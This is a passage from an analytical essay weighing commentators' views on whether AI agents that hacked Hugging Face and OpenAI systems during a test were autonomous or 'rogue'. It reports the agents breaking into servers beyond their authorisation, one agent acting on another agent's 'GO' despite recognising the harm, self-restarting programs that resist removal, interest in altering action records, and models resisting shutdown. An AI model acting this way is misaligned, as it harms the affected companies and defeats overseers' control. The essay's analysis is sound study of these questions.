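Khlaaf's charge that autonomy serves as an excuse doesn't depend on there having been a stunt. The economist Christian Catalini makes a similar argument in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He says that AI companies are in a race that rewards neglecting security, and that talk of what the agents wanted draws attention to the wrong problem. Platformer replies that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. People hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite, for example, while still accepting that the dog bit someone.

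A company may also find it convenient to deny that its models are autonomous, because calling them autonomous can increase its obligations. Fortune (2026) reports that in February safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own rules required. OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that this model hadn't demonstrated such autonomy.

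Whether the excuse argument holds therefore depends on the setting. It would hold for public opinion if readers blamed OpenAI less after reading about autonomous agents than after reading about badly supervised software. Researchers could test this by giving readers two versions of the same news report, but neither Khlaaf nor Catalini cites such a study.

### Assigned goals and goals of one's own

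The cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley told a science news site that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Häggström disputes almost nothing in the article's account of events, but he thinks its framing is deeply misleading. He compares the July agents to the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by relentlessly and competently pursuing its assigned goal of making paperclips. That AI never replaces its goal either, so if it also "didn't go rogue", the phrase gives no reason to feel safe.

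The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the most developed argument on the other side in *What Does AI Want?*. He argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that hold across every situation, belong to a coherent self and include a deep impulse to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets and no self to preserve. He thinks predictions of AI domination assume without argument that machines will have goals of the first kind.

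Boudry traces the difference between animal and AI deception to natural selection. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes become more common when the deception works. A deployed language model has no comparable stake, because its spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives. He therefore thinks models only appear to deceive, though he accepts that the appearance can be worrying enough.

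ACS's *Do AI agents have minds?*, by another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The philosopher argues that an agent's sub-goals mean nothing without the aims of the people who instruct it, just as a footballer's aim of running past a defender means nothing without the larger aim of scoring. On this view, a program would have agency only if its goals did not depend on a person's aims.

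Both arguments are about where a goal comes from and what it means, while Häggström's is about its effects. Breaking into Hugging Face was a sub-goal of passing a test, but according to Patel, the company still had to wipe and rebuild one of its core server clusters. Even if Boudry is right about where real goals come from, agents without real goals can do serious harm.

To refute Boudry, someone would have to find an agent that protected its own existence, or defended its goals against change, when this did nothing for its task. In a reply to a reader, Boudry says there is no evidence that the agent behind the attack resisted shutdown, and that everything ended when Hugging Face's security team intervened. The first claim fits METR's report that several agents ended their own runs early to get information for others, which a system with a drive to survive would be unlikely to do. The second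 claim is wrong, because most of the attacking agents had stopped before Hugging Face shut out the rest, and other agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems.

Patel cites Hugging Face's timeline, according to which the agents had set up programs on the company's servers that kept restarting themselves, so deleting the individual programs wouldn't have removed them. As far as anyone knows, the agents did this to help their search for information about the scorer. An agent may therefore build something that is hard to shut down even if it has no interest in its own survival.

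Boudry also doubts *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay running and gain resources, since both would help it succeed. He points out that a chess engine doesn't resist being switched off just before its winning move. The comparison fails for some language models, since several in Palisade's experiment resisted shutdown to finish their task. But clear instructions removed nearly all the resistance, which supports Boudry's other claim, that developers can make every goal conditional on further orders. The experiment also partly supports Häggström, since models may resist shutdown if a developer forgets to state that condition.

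Boudry's two categories leave out habits that are neither programmed in his sense nor chosen by the agent. He writes that AI systems don't want anything beyond what people have programmed into them. Nobody assigned the July agents the goal of improving one another's scores, yet METR describes a general inclination to help peers, including among agents that no longer expected to pass. In a smaller example, a model in the maze experiment kept collecting keys it didn't need. Neither behaviour was an assigned goal or looks like a drive to survive. Both probably come from training, and a developer may learn of such habits only when an agent acts on them.

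Boudry accepts that natural selection could give AI systems real drives after millions of rounds of copying and competition, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves. Patel asks whether smarter models, facing similar incentives to cheat, could manipulate the training of their successors, which could create a shorter path to such drives. If they could, an agent's conduct would affect how many later models behaved like it, which is close to the feedback that Boudry says is missing. The July research model trained while earlier agents were using a message board, so one group's habits may have shaped the next. No public evidence shows that any agent intended this.

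The two sides disagree less about policy than about philosophy. Boudry thinks a model could learn from human writing to imitate self-preservation, and that its behaviour might be indistinguishable from real self-preservation. He would therefore support hard limits on long-running autonomous agents that lack proper safeguards.

### Civilisations, sacrifices and feral machines

Patel's essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* tells the story as a historical epic with three civilisations: the agents that used a message board before July, those that attacked Hugging Face and those that later entered OpenAI's systems. It casts PHASEONE10841 as Philip of Macedon and its successor as Alexander the Great. In its account, agents become "giddy with excitement" when they find one another, and some sacrifice themselves for the rest.

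The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to this language. Gizmodo reports his concerns that the story could distract readers from OpenAI's lax isolation and testing, and could persuade some people that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. Rao finds Seth's criticism strongest where Patel describes feelings or a sense of passing time, as in the "human-subjective-week" of frustration that Patel imagines for agents stuck on impossible tasks.

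In an addendum answering his critics, Patel argued that the agents' behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without concepts such as intention, motivation and collaboration. He said he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilisation. He also thinks the choice of words matters less than whether such agents could escape human control.

His defence resembles Dennett's intentional stance, so the test is whether such language improves predictions. Some of Patel's language does. Someone who thought of the agents as trying to fool a scorer could have predicted that they would avoid looking at the answers to their own tasks, behaviour that would otherwise be baffling.

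Claims about what an agent wants are also meaningful, because evidence can show them to be wrong. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, said in July that the model "wanted to do well on an exam" and that hacking the company was the easiest way to do so. METR's findings support his account of the goal but not his claim that hacking was the easiest way to achieve it, since the agents could already produce the answers.

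"Sacrifice" fits the evidence less well, because it suggests that agents gave up something they valued. Patel cites a volunteer that hesitated before agreeing, but "helped when it had little to lose" describes most of METR's examples better. Calling agents "giddy" helps us predict almost nothing beyond what we could predict from "found the discovery useful", since agents wrote excited messages and then acted on the information.

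In an essay he labels as AI-assisted, Rao describes how a real similarity brings a familiar story to mind, and people then mistake parts of the story for evidence. He calls this the *Mitty effect*, after James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, who imagines ordinary errands as heroic adventures. Later agents, for instance, did inherit files from earlier ones, much as people inherit knowledge from their ancestors, but this doesn't show that the agents felt loyalty or feared death.

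Rao finds the same fault in theories. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz presented the incident as almost exactly what people worried about AI had predicted. According to Rao, Mowshowitz even counted the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer in the theory's favour, because a well-designed test would have had the check the agents imagined. One incident is a weak test of a theory that gains support whether the agents are right or wrong. Rao wants people who hold the theory to say in advance what would count against it, and he asks the same of security experts.

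Sceptics can also draw conclusions too quickly. Rao grants that the agents used ordinary hacking techniques but denies that this makes their organisation ordinary, just as the chemistry of ant trails doesn't make an ant colony merely a chemical process. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, says that AI can't take independent actions and that the actions of OpenAI's agents were unexpected but not restricted. Higgins was writing about later reports that agents had entered government databases. The claim that the actions were not restricted doesn't fit the events of July, when the agents' instructions ruled out other routes to the flag.

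Few of these writers defend the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. In their October essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Archer and Nobel Suhendra also reject the word but hold that AI systems still pose risks. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advises journalists on how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines.

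In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez propose "feral" as a substitute, meaning something that was once tame and became worse than wild after slipping out of control. Their example is imported goats that destroyed the vegetation of islands. The word usefully avoids implying a motive, but the comparison is imperfect because feral goats feed themselves and breed, while the July agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. Boudry thinks that today's AI is still fully domesticated. He argues that people can domesticate a system without understanding its inner workings, just as breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

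In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center suggests thinking of some agents as a new species. He is mainly describing agents he expects in the near future, which no one would be able to control or answer for. The comparison may suit those agents, if they appear, better than the July agents.

### What written reasoning can prove about motives

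Most claims about why the July agents acted as they did rest on what the agents wrote. A chain of thought is not a transcript of the computation that produces it, and a model can write a sentence that has little to do with its next action. Rao argues that the text can still matter, because the model reads it before continuing. If an agent writes that the scorer probably checks how it obtained its answer, that note can influence the rest of its run and any other agents that read it.

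To test whether an agent's reasoning affects its behaviour, researchers can replace the reasoning with "working on it" and see whether the agent still opens the same files and sends the same messages. If it does, the reasoning had no effect. METR couldn't try this because it had no access to the research model.

The next best evidence is behaviour that makes sense only if the agent acted on what it wrote. There is such evidence for the agents' belief in a strict scorer. Many of them held back answers that would have passed, which is hard to explain unless the belief was guiding them.

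One agent's change of mind is more ambiguous. Rao recounts a case from OpenAI's report in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived and went ahead. Its access had not changed, so Rao takes this as powerful evidence that the agent's interpretation of its situation guided its behaviour. But the agent might have gone ahead anyway and used the message as a justification. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the agent from the same point without the message, preferably many times.

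In this case, the agent seems to have been looking for permission, which doesn't fit a system pursuing its own agenda. But it accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to give it, so it still acted without a human decision.

Another worry is that agents may deliberately deceive in their chain of thought. METR noticed that agents interested in changing the records of their actions showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. This makes it less likely that they wrote their reasoning with a reader in mind, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was complete or that later models will write as openly.

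A sincere explanation can also be false. Rao cites Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", in which a robot runs a power station perfectly while believing that it serves a divine Master. The belief guides the robot's work but does not correctly explain why the work succeeds. Similarly, an agent that writes about loyalty to its peers could be following a habit from training and using "loyalty" as the nearest available word for it.

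Rao recommends separating four kinds of statement that accounts of the incident tend to mix. The table applies them to an agent that used its run to gather information about the scorer.

| Kind of statement | Example | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | The agent set a trip-wire and ended its run | Records of its actions |
| The agent's own description | It wrote that doing so was altruistic | Its written reasoning |
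| Interpretation of what the action did | It spent its remaining budget on a result that only others could use | Both of these, plus knowledge of what it stood to gain |
| Claim about its inner life | It felt loyalty and gave its life for its comrades | Nothing in the published record |

METR's investigation can support statements of the first three kinds, with more uncertainty at each step. Seth's objection applies mainly to the fourth. An agent that writes in excited capital letters has produced the language people use when excited, and the text would look the same whether or not anything felt excitement.

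### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Rao divides autonomy into three parts. *Goal autonomy* would mean that the agents invented an independent final goal, which he says nobody has demonstrated. He thinks the agents clearly showed *planning autonomy*, in which they work out their own methods and intermediate aims, and appear to have shown *organisational autonomy* to a significant degree. The table compares these with other meanings in use.

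| What autonomy or agency requires | Where the meaning comes from | Did the July agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative to act without waiting for instructions | Mollick | Yes |
| Operating independently over extended periods | OpenAI's safety rules, as Fortune describes them | Apparently, since some ran for days |
| Choosing methods and intermediate aims | Rao's planning autonomy | Yes |
| Creating an organisation that nobody assigned | Rao's organisational autonomy | To some degree, though OpenAI had trained for collaboration |
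| Final goals that no person stands behind | Rao's goal autonomy and the philosopher in ACS | Nobody has shown it |
| A stake in its own continuation | Boudry's account of real goals | Nobody has shown it |

Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which row of the table they mean. Khlaaf's denial of autonomy is consistent with Mollick's claim about initiative if she means the last two rows. Buckley and Häggström agree about every row that concerns the agents' final goal, but disagree about how dangerous the kinds of autonomy in the other rows are. Persistence is closest to the second row, because an agent that keeps working after a setback, when a person would otherwise have taken over, has operated independently for longer. Persistence alone is not evidence of the kinds of autonomy in the last two rows, because an agent can be just as persistent in pursuing a goal that someone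 else chose.

Some disagreements would remain whatever definition of autonomy was used. Khlaaf and Cotra disagree about what similar agents would do in a well-secured test with an honest way to stop. Boudry and Häggström differ on whether more capable agents will still stop when people tell them to. Patel and Seth disagree partly about how a vivid story affects its readers. Experiments could address all of these. Rao suggests some such experiments, including telling agents to regard one another as competitors and removing social words from their messages while keeping the facts.

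The meaning of "autonomy" also matters when a safety rule depends on it. OpenAI and its critics could dispute whether GPT-5.3-Codex had shown "long-range autonomy" because the phrase doesn't specify a number of hours or a test. METR's time horizon wouldn't settle the question because it doesn't measure how long an agent works alone. A rule would be easier to apply if it specified how long an agent may run without a human decision and what the agent must do when it meets a restriction.
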